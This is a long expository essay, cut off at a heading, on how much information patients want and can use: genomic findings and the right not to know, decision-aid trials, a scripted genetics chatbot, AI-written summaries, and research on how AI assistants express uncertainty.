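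*The role of digital tools in the delivery of genomic medicine* (Shickh, Rafferty and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings of 52 counselling sessions from the trial. In nearly half of the sessions without the tool, the participant said little or nothing until the counsellor asked for a decision. One then answered, "I'm across the board yes." People who had used the tool asked more questions and gave more reasons. One woman hesitated over whether to include carrier status, then decided to include it after the counsellor explained what it could mean for her son.

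The tool may not fully account for the difference. In the recorded sessions, 18 of the 21 people who had used it had a university degree, compared with 20 of the 31 who had not used it. The same counsellor also led every session. Still, the longer answers let her tell whether the person had understood the categories, which she couldn't do from a bare "yes to everything".

Gajic (2019), in *Study finds online tool helps patients demystify the ‘Pandora’s box’*, reported that the team planned to use AI in the next version of the tool to adapt it to each patient's preferences, values, health literacy and experiences.

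### The argument for a right not to know

Some of the people in these studies did not want to know. Defenders of a right not to know hold that clinicians should respect this, even when the information is accurate and concerns the person's own body. Their argument has four premises:

1. A competent adult has authority over his own life, including over what he learns about his own body.
2. Some information can do lasting harm, and nobody can unlearn it.
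3. Whether a piece of information would do a person more harm than good depends on his values and circumstances, which he usually knows better than a clinician does.
4. He can understand what kind of information he is turning down without learning the information itself.

If he then turns it down, the clinician should not tell him.

A father in the English interviews, whom the researchers call Simon, illustrates the second and third premises. He joined the sequencing project to get a diagnosis for his disabled daughter and refused all other findings. He thought that hearing he had an 80% chance of some future illness would change how he lived and could destroy a good life. Another father, Malcolm, was trying to be a responsible parent just as Simon was, but he accepted every finding because he wanted to see his son grow up.

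Critics can reply that such harm is rare. Vears and colleagues found no good evidence that receiving results causes significant, lasting psychological harm. In their French study, Viora-Dupont and colleagues saw no serious psychological concerns, though some findings affected families. But that study followed people who had chosen to be told, so it cannot show how those who refused would have fared if they had been told.

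Another objection is that ignorance makes people less free, because a man who doesn't know his risk cannot plan for it. Defenders answer that he used his freedom when he chose not to know, and this seems right as long as he knew what he was refusing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which researchers have tested most directly.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *NIH researchers find many people want secondary genomic findings after initially refusing* describes a follow-up study by the institute and a sister institute. In the original study, 8,678 people had agreed to receive findings about treatable or preventable diseases and 165 had refused. When the researchers gave refusers more information, about half changed their minds. Nearly three-quarters of those who switched believed they had said yes the first time.

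AJMC's *Study explores why people refuse to hear about secondary genetic findings* reports that 41 people switched, which suggests that only about 80 of the 165 took part. About a year had passed since their original choice, so some had probably forgotten it. Some interviewees in *Views of rare disease participants in a UK whole-genome sequencing study* were also unsure what they had decided, though many clearly remembered discussing secondary findings. *Parents’ motivations, concerns and understanding of genome sequencing* reports that staff usually spent less than five minutes on the subject in an earlier set of recorded consent appointments, which is a likely reason for the confusion.

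The NHGRI team concluded that researchers should return treatable findings by default, without asking first, while letting people opt out. The data more firmly support a weaker conclusion, that a ticked box is poor evidence of a refusal. About half of the refusers held to their decision after learning more, so some people do want the right not to know. A ticked box is also poor evidence of acceptance. Six people who had originally accepted changed their answers too, and acceptors outnumbered refusers by more than 50 to one. If 2% of acceptors had said yes by mistake, that would be about 170 people, more than all the refusers.

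### Treatable dangers and relatives

The case for disclosing by default is that unintentionally refusing a result is worse than unintentionally accepting one. A woman who unintentionally refuses a BRCA1 result may miss the chance to prevent a cancer, while one who unintentionally accepts it can at least act on the unwelcome news. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics took this view in 2013, when it recommended that laboratories always report variants in 56 genes, whatever the reason for the test. It changed the policy a year later to let patients opt out.

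A treatable danger weakens the second premise, because the information now offers a benefit to set against the harm. It does not obviously defeat the first premise. Competent adults may refuse treatment, and it would be odd if they could refuse an operation but not the news that they might need one. Early intervention was available for every finding offered in the English project, so the six people who refused everything were refusing useful information. A treatable danger does justify more care over the refusal. The decision-relevant minimum here includes that some of the results concern diseases doctors can prevent or treat, and that a person who declines may lose that chance. A clinician can say this to everyone without revealing anyone's result.

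A finding that matters to relatives is harder to handle, because the first premise gives a person authority only over his own life. If he has a harmful variant, each of his siblings may have it too, and his refusal could keep them all from finding out. Boardman and Hale found that people who accepted findings and people who declined them both had mixed feelings about a duty to inform relatives. Asking him separately whether the clinic may contact his family helps only a little, since he will probably guess why the clinic wrote to his sister.

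Some projects have dealt with this by giving each person a veto. The English project returned a cystic fibrosis finding only if both members of a couple took part and agreed. The French study could not include a family if one parent objected. These rules protect a person who does not want to know, but they withhold the information from a partner who does. No rule satisfies both, and the case for disclosure is probably strongest where a relative could still prevent a serious illness.

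### Questions that give away their answers

When a clinician asks "Do you want to hear the survival figures?", the question itself may tell the patient that his outlook is poor. Suppose that 10 of her 100 patients have a poor outlook. She asks all 10, because she is worried about upsetting them, and five of the other 90. A patient who is asked now has a 10 in 15 chance of having a poor outlook, up from 10 in 100. Even if he declines the figures, he has already learned that his outlook is probably poor.

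After a clinician asks a patient what they want to know, the odds of bad news are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how often she asks when the news is bad to how often she asks when it is not. If she asks everyone, the ratio is 1 and the patient learns nothing about the news from being asked. Saying "I ask all my patients this" helps only if she does ask them all.

Asking people which categories of result they want is more dependable before anybody knows the results, because the clinician can't give them away. The French families chose their categories before their results were ready. In NCGENES, the researchers asked after the main test but before analysing the relevant genes. To counter the assumption that the results already existed, they told participants that the analysis would start only if they requested it. Participants could decline by not telephoning, so they never had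 to refuse in front of a clinician.

Bouffler, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Two-step offer and return of multiple types of additional genomic findings*, set out a plan to do something similar for families of critically ill children in Australia. Parents receive the offer three to six months after the child's diagnostic result, and the laboratory examines the stored data only for the categories they accept. The delay is also meant to spare parents a complicated choice at a terrible time. Several of the UK parents in the consent research found it overwhelming to discuss secondary findings alongside the main test. Bouffler and colleagues also cite a study in which the offer put some families off having the test at all.

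A clinic can still reveal the answer later, for example by telephoning with good news and arranging a visit for bad news. In NCGENES the category, not the result, determined whether people heard by telephone or in person. People may also change their minds, as one user of the Toronto tool predicted she might within a year. A clinic can allow for this by asking again, as long as it asks everyone at the same point. The French clinicians confirmed each family's choice at the results appointment, whether or not there was anything to report.

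Asking in advance works less well for a question about survival, because by then the patient often knows he has cancer and the clinician may already have seen the scan. She can still ask at the first appointment, before the scan, what he would like to hear about when the results arrive. The categories she offers need to be broad enough to cover both good and bad news, such as "how things are likely to go over the next few years" rather than "how long you have left."

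### An assistant reading a user's test results

Suppose a woman uploads a genetic report to an AI assistant and asks what it shows about her cholesterol. The report also lists a BRCA1 variant and a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease. Unlike the laboratory in NCGENES, the assistant cannot easily postpone the analysis, because it takes in the whole report at once. If it asks "Would you like to hear about your Alzheimer's risk?" only when the risk is high, it discloses the high risk by asking.

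The assistant could ask before she uploads the file, or offer every user the same categories whatever the file contains, such as the answer to their own question, other results that a doctor could act on, and results that nobody can yet do much about. It should describe each category in a sentence or two with an example, and mention that some results could matter to relatives. Patients in the Toronto trial revised their choices when they learned what a category covered, and they had a counsellor to ask.

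The categories also call for different defaults. The evidence on mistaken refusals supports telling the user about treatable dangers unless she clearly opts out, and the assistant can announce this rule in advance. She would then hear about the BRCA1 variant even though she asked only about cholesterol. For conditions that nobody can treat or prevent, it makes more sense to tell her only if she says she wants to know, since fewer than half of the French parents favored reporting them.

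A stored preference such as "always tell me everything" should not count as that yes. A user may have chosen it while asking about a mortgage, and the people in NCGENES show that a general intention may not lead to a request for a particular result. An assistant that remembers a refusal should also check from time to time whether it still holds, on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the assistant has found.

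The assistant must not give false reassurance when it leaves something out. If the woman has declined the third category, the assistant can say that it has covered the results she asked for, but should not say that the rest of the report is fine. If she later asks whether there is anything else, it can remind her which category she declined and ask whether she wants to hear it, in the same words it would use if that category had nothing in it. She also has the report and can read it whenever she likes, so her refusal limits only what the assistant brings up.

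## How much detail a person wants and can use

A patient can say which subjects she wants to hear about without saying how much detail she wants on each. Suppose a woman has had surgery for a type of breast cancer that responds to hormone therapy. Her oncologist recommends hormone therapy, and she has to decide whether to have chemotherapy as well. She says she wants to know everything.

Adjuvant!, an online calculator that oncologists have used to help women decide whether to add chemotherapy to hormone therapy, displayed four bars: no further treatment, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, and both together. Each bar was divided into women who survive, women who die of the cancer, women who die of something else, and women who survive because of the treatment. That is more than a dozen figures, and a patient might remember three of them. Her decision depends mostly on how many more women like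 her survive with the added chemotherapy (say, 3 in 100) and what it would put all 100 through.

What she asks for, what she can take in and what her decision needs are therefore three different amounts.

### Asking for more than one can use

People tend to ask for a lot of information, as most patients in the UK cancer survey did. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett note in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people can use only a limited number of variables in a decision but often say they want more information. In *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?*, Damman, Hendriks and colleagues (2009) saw this in interviews about choosing a healthcare provider. Participants called much of the information important, used little of it when they chose, and changed their minds about which parts mattered.

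A person may have good reasons to ask for everything, such as wanting to be sure that nobody is hiding anything or wanting to look something up later. But her request is a poor guide to how much she can use at one sitting.

Many people find numbers particularly hard to use. The National Academies describe a survey in which 17% of Americans could not work out how many people in 1,000 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. Only 24% could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage.

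*Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) starts from the requirements of informed consent to establish what information a decision needs. Patients should learn how the condition is likely to develop without treatment, what each option involves, and how likely its benefits and harms are. For a test, they should also learn how often it gives a wrong result and what would happen next.

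The legal standard for disclosure has moved from what doctors agree patients should hear, to what a reasonable person in the patient's position would need, to what this particular patient considers important. A fixed list cannot meet this last standard. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues give the example of men with early prostate cancer who worry about "the cancer spreading". Some want to know how likely it is to spread, while others want to know where, because they dread a tumour in the brain more than one elsewhere. A clinician could give both groups more detail about spread and still leave out what mattered to them.

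### Experiments in which less was better

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether people make better hospital choices when they have less to read. The participants were 303 working-age adults with a range of education (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006). In the first of three experiments, people compared three hospitals using either five facts about cost and quality or nine facts, some unrelated to quality. Those given fewer facts understood the important ones better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital.

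The other two experiments varied how the information was presented. People chose better when only the most important measure was easy to evaluate, and when higher numbers always meant better performance. The effects were particularly strong in people less comfortable with numbers.

In *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2008) tested four graphics for the chemotherapy decision described above. They asked 1,619 women aged 40 to 74 to imagine a patient with a tumour that responds to hormones, and randomly assigned each woman to one graphic. The first copied the calculator's four bars. The second dropped the two options without hormone therapy, since doctors recommend it for such patients. The third kept all four options but replaced the bars with pictographs, which are grids of small icons. The fourth used pictographs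 to show only the two options with hormone therapy.

Of the women who saw the two-option pictograph, 77% correctly reported how much chemotherapy would add, compared with 51% of those who saw the original bars. The pictograph group also answered faster, in a median of 28 seconds rather than 42. Each change helped on its own, so the gain did not come only from the switch to icons.

*A demonstration of "less can be more" in risk graphics* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2010) reports a later experiment with 832 women. One group saw pictographs with all four outcomes, and the other saw pictographs that left out deaths and showed only the survivors with and without the added treatment. When asked for the total chance of survival with both treatments, 63% of the survival-only group gave the right figure, compared with 50% of the group that saw all four outcomes.

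Choosing what to leave out of an explanation can also influence the patient's decision. Of the women who saw the shorter version, 43% were interested in adding chemotherapy, compared with 50% of those who saw all the outcomes, and a second study with 714 women again found less interest. The researchers call the death figures redundant, and readers can work out total deaths by subtracting the survivors from 100. But that total does not show how many deaths are from cancer and how many are from other causes, which a woman might want to know before accepting a treatment that prevents only cancer deaths.

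According to *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, the earlier studies of survival graphics for this treatment also left out side effects. A woman could answer the survival question correctly and still not know enough to decide whether the benefit was worth the side effects.

### Trials that found little difference, or the opposite

Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, started from the common estimate that people can use about four to six features when they compare options. They showed 414 Dutch adults 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that performed hip and knee replacements. Average scores on five comprehension questions were 4.0, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1. After adjusting for differences between people, they found slightly lower comprehension with seven facts than with three,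 but no such drop with 11 or 15. Age and literacy affected comprehension more than the number of facts did.

The task was easy, which limits how far this contradicts Peters and colleagues. One hospital matched or beat the others on nearly everything, and at least 97% of each group chose it. Participants could look at the table while they answered. In the American experiment, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against price. Extra facts may do little harm when someone is looking up an answer but more when they have to make a trade-off.

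Trials of decision aids mostly favor more detail, though Cochrane's comparison of detailed and simpler aids found only a small advantage. Among the 21 such trials that Feldman-Stewart and colleagues reviewed, the clearest exception involved patients with low literacy, who learned more from an aid with less information. That aid also had plainer wording and illustrations, so the shorter content may not be the only reason they learned more.

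The largest direct test of length concerned the PSA decision. In *Evaluating two decision aids for Australian men supporting informed decisions*, Pickles, Kazda and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned men aged 45 to 60 either a ten-page online aid or a two-page version. About 3,000 men completed the questions. On a combined measure of knowledge, attitude and intention, 38% of men with the long aid made an informed choice, compared with 33% with the short one (interval for the difference, roughly 1 to 8 points).

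The extra eight pages helped men understand ideas more than figures. 34% of men who had the long aid picked the best description of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble), compared with 24% of those who had the short one. But when asked how many men screening overdiagnoses, 29% of the long-aid group and 33% of the short-aid group gave the right number. The long-aid group did slightly better on the two questions about deaths.

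Fewer men with the long aid intended to have the test (53% compared with 59%), and fewer planned to have it with a favorable attitude but too little knowledge (24% compared with 32%). That gain is worthwhile for men who are willing to read ten pages. But about six in ten men with the long aid still did not make an informed choice, so adding pages leaves most of the problem unsolved.

These results may differ because the researchers removed or added different kinds of information. Peters and colleagues removed facts unrelated to quality, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues removed treatments that the patient was not considering. The longer decision aids added explanation of the decision itself, and the quiz then tested people on that explanation. A designer can safely cut information that people don't need for the decision, but cutting the explanation of a difficult idea such as overdiagnosis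 probably leaves them knowing less.

### Ask-tell-ask and teach-back

Unlike a leaflet, a clinician can adjust the amount of information during the conversation, and ask-tell-ask is a routine for doing this. The clinician asks what the patient already knows and would like to know, tells them one or two things in plain words, and then asks what they made of that and whether they want to go on.

The woman deciding about chemotherapy might start by saying she has heard it is the only way to stop cancer coming back. Her oncologist can then begin by correcting that mistake instead of describing the history of the drugs. The oncologist explains that hormone therapy also lowers the risk, and that chemotherapy would save about three more women in 100. If the patient replies "Only three?", the oncologist knows she understood the figure and should probably discuss what the treatment is like next. If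 the patient looks blank, the oncologist shouldn't give her a second statistic.

The routine is plausible because it lets clinicians judge how much information a person can absorb by observing how she responds to it. Clinicians usually learn it alongside other communication skills, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

Teach-back is a stricter version of the second "ask". The clinician asks the patient to restate the point in her own words, often taking responsibility for any confusion: "I want to check that I explained this properly. How would you describe the choice to your sister?" If the patient gets it wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. A restatement shows the clinician what the patient understood, which a yes to "Does that make sense?" does not.

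*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the trial evidence on consent. In one systematic review, all three spoken interventions that used teach-back, or that tested patients and corrected their answers, improved comprehension. So did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. Three interventions are not many, and counts of successes don't measure how large the gains were. A patient who has just restated a fact has also practiced answering a quiz question about it. Across the reviews the paper cites, effects on later recall were less consistent.

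An assistant could use teach-back too, without getting impatient. But someone who has typed a quick question may find it tiresome to be tested on the answer, so teach-back makes most sense before a serious decision. Koliou and colleagues also warn that completing a teach-back prompt does not establish that a patient is able to consent.

### A chatbot with a short script and optional detail

The BRIDGE trial tested a chatbot that gave everyone the same core explanation and let them ask for more. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 3,073 patients in Utah and New York who did not have cancer but whose family history qualified them for genetic testing for cancer risk. The researchers invited 1,554 of them to use the chatbot and 1,519 to make an appointment with a genetic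 counsellor. The chatbot followed a script rather than using a language model. A research team wrote the script to cover what a counsellor would say, and users moved through it mostly by choosing from set replies.

In an equivalence trial like this one, researchers set the largest difference they would tolerate beforehand, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. In the chatbot group, 25.7% completed the session before testing, compared with 23.8% in the counsellor group. The difference was 2.0 points (interval −1.1 to 5.0), well within the limit of 11. Rates of genetic testing were also equivalent by the trial's standard, at 12.3% in the chatbot group and 13.6% in the counsellor group (interval −3.7 to 1.1, limit 5). However, that interval does not rule out a loss of about a quarter of the tests with the chatbot. Significantly more people in the counsellor group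 ordered a test.

The trial by Kaphingst and colleagues found that a short script with optional detail did not lower uptake. It did not measure understanding, so it cannot show whether people who got the script knew as much as those who talked to a counsellor.

In *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues (2025) examined the chatbot's transcripts to see what users had asked for. At nine points in the script, users could choose to see more or move on. Of the 391 who finished, 14% never chose to see more, 39% did so once, 24% twice and 24% three or more times.

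| Optional detail | Users who opened it |
|---|---|
| Overview of genetics and cancer | 77.2% |
| Ways to lower cancer risk | 30.7% |
| Which genes the test covers | 28.4% |
| Which medical records led to the invitation | 28.1% |
| Types of test result | 6.6% |
| What a positive result means | 2.6% |
| Gene mutations | 1.5% |
| Cancer risk in percentages | 1.0% |
| Why the risk is a range | 0% |

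The overview came first, which may explain some of its popularity. Yi and colleagues found that, after the overview, an item's position in the script had little to do with whether people opened it. Users seem to have preferred practical information, such as what they could do about their risk, to an explanation of the figures. Some may have felt that the core script had already told them enough. Four of 391 people opened the risk percentages, and nobody opened the explanation of why they vary. If a designer puts an essential fact behind an optional button, most people will probably miss it.

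The menu's nine topics also left out cost and insurance coverage. Only 41 users typed a question of their own, but this was the most common subject among their 62 questions. An assistant that offers a list of further details should therefore leave room for requests that aren't on it.

People who opened three or more topics were less likely to want the test than those who opened none (odds ratio 0.33, interval 0.12 to 0.91). The association was no longer statistically significant in a model that adjusted for race and ethnicity, but that model also included fewer people. Even if the association is real, the detail may not have discouraged people, because those who were already hesitant had more reason to look for it.

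### Summaries written by AI

An assistant can write a short version of almost any document on request. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia tested whether patients understand such summaries as well as ones written by people. They studied 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread, randomly assigning 66 to summaries generated by ChatGPT-4o and 67 to Cochrane's plain-language summaries, all in Croatian. Each patient read about psychological support and exercise during treatment. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had which version.

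The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to do what the summary described, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found no significant overall difference in this or in comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in the decision. An analysis they planned after seeing the results supported equivalence on everything except confidence. The results differed somewhat by subject, and patients felt more confident after reading the AI-written summary on psychological support than after reading the original.

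This is encouraging for AI-written summaries, especially as ChatGPT-4o was an old model by the time the trial ended. But every patient in a group received the same text, so the trial did not test whether adjusting the length or detail to each reader would help. Intention is also an odd measure of an explanation, because a good summary might leave some readers less keen.

Text about risk is harder to shorten than text about exercise. In their review, Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a language model edited consent documents for liver surgery. The sentences became shorter and two readability scores improved, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than those in the originals. None of the review's studies of AI-edited consent documents showed that the editing improved patients' understanding.

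### Layers or a length setting

An assistant could ask at the start whether the user wants a short answer or a detailed one. This takes a second, and a person who uses the assistant every day may be glad to set it once. It also spares a frightened or tired person a long answer. But the user has to choose before knowing what the longer answer contains. Damman and colleagues concluded that people formed their preferences gradually as they worked through the information, which suggests that the start is a bad time to ask. A length setting also doesn't identify the content a user needs, as with the men who were worried about cancer spreading.

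A layered answer gives the main point first and offers more detail on request, so the user can read it before deciding whether to see more. In *Cocreation with Dutch patients of decision‐relevant information to support shared decision‐making*, breast cancer patients who helped to design the information wanted an overview at the beginning and options for more detail later. The weakness of layering is that people open very few layers, as Yi and colleagues found.

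None of these trials compared the two approaches, but layers seem the better default as long as the first layer contains the minimum a person needs to make the decision. A stored preference for short or long answers can then control how many further layers the assistant shows without being asked, but it should not affect the first layer. The assistant should also describe what each further layer contains, since "Would you like more detail?" doesn't tell the user what the detail is about. If the assistant needs the user to answer a question, it should keep the surrounding text short, because people can easily overlook a question in a long reply.

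For the woman deciding about chemotherapy, the first layer would cover the three extra survivors in 100, the 97 who would go through the treatment without living longer because of it, and the most important side effects. The assistant could then offer to explain how long the side effects last, how the figures might differ for her tumour, or what the treatment would mean for her work. If she asks for everything, it can give her the rest in the same order, keeping the figures she needs at the top.

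## How much uncertainty to tell

A short answer can mislead by sounding more certain than the evidence warrants. "Chemotherapy saves three more women in 100" reads the same whether the figure comes from ten large trials or one small one. How much uncertainty an assistant should include depends on what is uncertain.

### Chance, doubt about the figure, and doubt about the answer

Suppose a van driver's doctor has offered him a new tablet to prevent migraines. He asks an assistant whether it will make him drowsy.

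| Kind of uncertainty | How the assistant could word it | What the driver can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | "About 12 in 100 people who take this tablet become drowsy, and nobody can say in advance whether you will." | Take the first doses on days when he isn't driving |
| Doubt about the figure | "Studies put the number somewhere between 5 and 20 in 100." | Choose a tablet with better-known effects, or wait for more studies |
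| The assistant's doubt about its answer | "I may be confusing this tablet with a similar one." | Check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist |

Even when researchers know exactly how often a drug causes a side effect, chance still affects who gets it. The rate itself may also be uncertain because the evidence is limited, and better studies can reduce that uncertainty. Separately, the assistant may be very unsure of its answer even if researchers settled the question years ago. A vague hedge such as "it may cause drowsiness" could express any of these uncertainties, so a driver taking the drug can't tell whether to plan around the risk, wait for better evidence or check the answer elsewhere.

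Most decision aids give the chances of each outcome. The 12 in 100 figure is part of the decision-relevant minimum, because the driver can't weigh up the tablet without it. Telling patients how uncertain the figure is causes more controversy. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises clinicians against doing so by default, partly because a single figure is hard enough to explain. A patient who hears that 30 of 100 people like him will die within five years already has to cope with not knowing whether he will be one of them.

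### Ranges around a personal cancer risk

In *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2011) tested how people react to uncertainty in a risk estimate. They asked adults aged 40 and over to imagine receiving an estimate of their own risk of colorectal cancer. In the first of two online experiments, with 240 people, some saw a single figure (9%) and others a range (5% to 13%), either in words or as a graphic.

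The range made people more worried, especially when they read it in words and when they were not optimistic by nature. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, though, the graphic version of the range reduced worry. In the second experiment, with 135 people and fuller versions of both formats, words and graphics had similar effects. Han and colleagues did not publish average scores, so it is unclear how much worry increased.

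Extra worry can be reasonable, because someone who learns that her risk could be 13% has more reason for concern than someone who has heard only 9%. In focus groups that Han's team held earlier with 48 adults, most people found the range more worrying, but some found it less worrying or didn't care.

A later Dutch experiment with 239 adults used the same figures and found that the range had no overall effect on worry or perceived risk. But it raised perceived risk among people who had entered details into an online calculator and received a "personal" estimate, though not among those who saw the same numbers as a general risk. The participants were mostly women recruited through friends and Facebook groups, and they too were imagining the situation. Still, the result is relevant to assistants because they can easily turn a general figure into a personal one.

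### A range compared with "some uncertainty"

Clinicians and scientists often fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. For example, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

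The table shows the pooled effects of telling people about uncertainty, compared with not telling them, in the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What people reported | With a numerical range | With a statement that the figure could be higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
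| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 higher | 0.88 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.15 lower | 0.55 lower |
| Trust in the people who produced it | No clear difference | 0.21 lower |

Giving a numerical range reduced trust only a little, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it more. The researchers suggest that being precise about doubt makes it look less like incompetence. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed slightly more uncertainty than other readers did, but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make people see it as more uncertain, so an assistant that writes "around 12 in 100" has probably not conveyed any doubt.

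Another experiment makes ranges look less useful. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people found the number about equally uncertain. They seem to have noticed the range without judging how wide it was. The assistant would therefore have to explain to the driver that the new tablet would be safer for him than most alternatives if the figure is 5 in 100, but not if it is 20 in 100.

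*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with health statistics early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding the range (10% to 34%) reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points, and saying only that there was some uncertainty reduced it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

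In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 UK adults figures for current or forecast deaths. Adding a range did not reduce trust, but it also did not make the figures seem more uncertain. People who read that the forecast of 591 deaths a day could be anywhere from 371 to 1,081 rated it no less certain than people who saw only the 591. If trust held up because people ignored the range, then the range did not help them understand how uncertain the figure was. None of these experiments tested whether a range helped people make better decisions, and a national statistic is less personal than the risk of a side effect.

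### Who likes to hear about uncertainty

People can react to disclosed uncertainty in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. In *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science* (Ratcliff and Wicke, 2022), Americans read a news article about a discovery in the genetics of depression. Some versions presented the finding as certain and others as uncertain, and they attributed that judgment either to the scientists who did the research or to outsiders. Disclosing the uncertainty had no overall effect on how people judged the research. But people who liked hearing about the limits of studies found the source more credible when the article disclosed them. In a related experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, disclosure reduced credibility only among people who didn't much like such information.

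Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, explains that readers also saw researchers as more objective when the researchers, rather than someone else, disclosed the uncertainty. This gives an assistant some reason to attribute doubt to the researchers if they expressed it themselves ("the researchers say their trial was too small to be sure").

Survey results suggest that many people want both a clear answer and its caveats. In the survey, 2,008 American adults rated how far they agreed with statements about liking to know the caveats of new findings and, separately, with statements about preferring definitive answers. The two sets of ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.12 to 0.21). A single slider from "certain" to "uncertain" would misrepresent people who want both. An answer that starts with a clear recommendation and then gives the range might suit them better.

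### How an assistant words its own doubt

A language model generates each answer from probabilities, which researchers can use to calculate how confident the model is. Users normally see only the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' confidence with how confident people were in the answers they read. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from three models that are now old, with the models' default explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

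Participants generally overestimated how likely the models' answers were to be right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, participants had more confidence in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities favored the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

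In the second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them spot errors. This is another reason to keep the first layer of an answer short.

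The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. A hedge therefore helps most when the user can check the answer, so the driver needs to hear about the leaflet as well as the doubt.

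Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". With "I'm pretty sure it's", which means much the same as "fairly sure", they relied on only 52%.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

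All this assumes that the assistant hedges in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when researchers used their knowledge of the correct answers to hedge only wrong answers, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

When the model chose where to hedge, about three in ten of its hedges were on correct answers. People's acceptance of those answers fell from 87% to 49%, while their acceptance of the errors it hedged fell only from 57% to 41%. They also accepted slightly more of the errors it didn't hedge (62% instead of 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the answer was right. The differences between the self-hedging model and the version without hedges were not statistically significant, so the harm is plausible but not established.

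Newer models still misjudge their own reliability. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), found that current commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. They were underconfident on the easiest tasks, so they may hedge where users need it least. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, although these users often have the most at stake.

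Showing uncertainty in more detail may not help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which highlighting uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relationships between facts led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking for themselves.

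Developers also have a commercial reason to make assistants sound sure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with answers that seemed confident and were dissatisfied with individual refusals. But they rated assistants that sometimes refused no lower overall, so admitting doubt may do less commercial harm than users' reactions to single answers suggest.

Training can improve how an assistant words its uncertainty, but only a test of users' decisions can show whether the wording protects them from errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), people compared how two versions of an assistant expressed uncertainty. Their instructions were to consider whether the hedges were natural, helpful and suited to the context, and to ignore whether the answers were correct. Such ratings can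 show that a hedge reads well, but not how it affects users' decisions.

### When a user says "just give me the answer"

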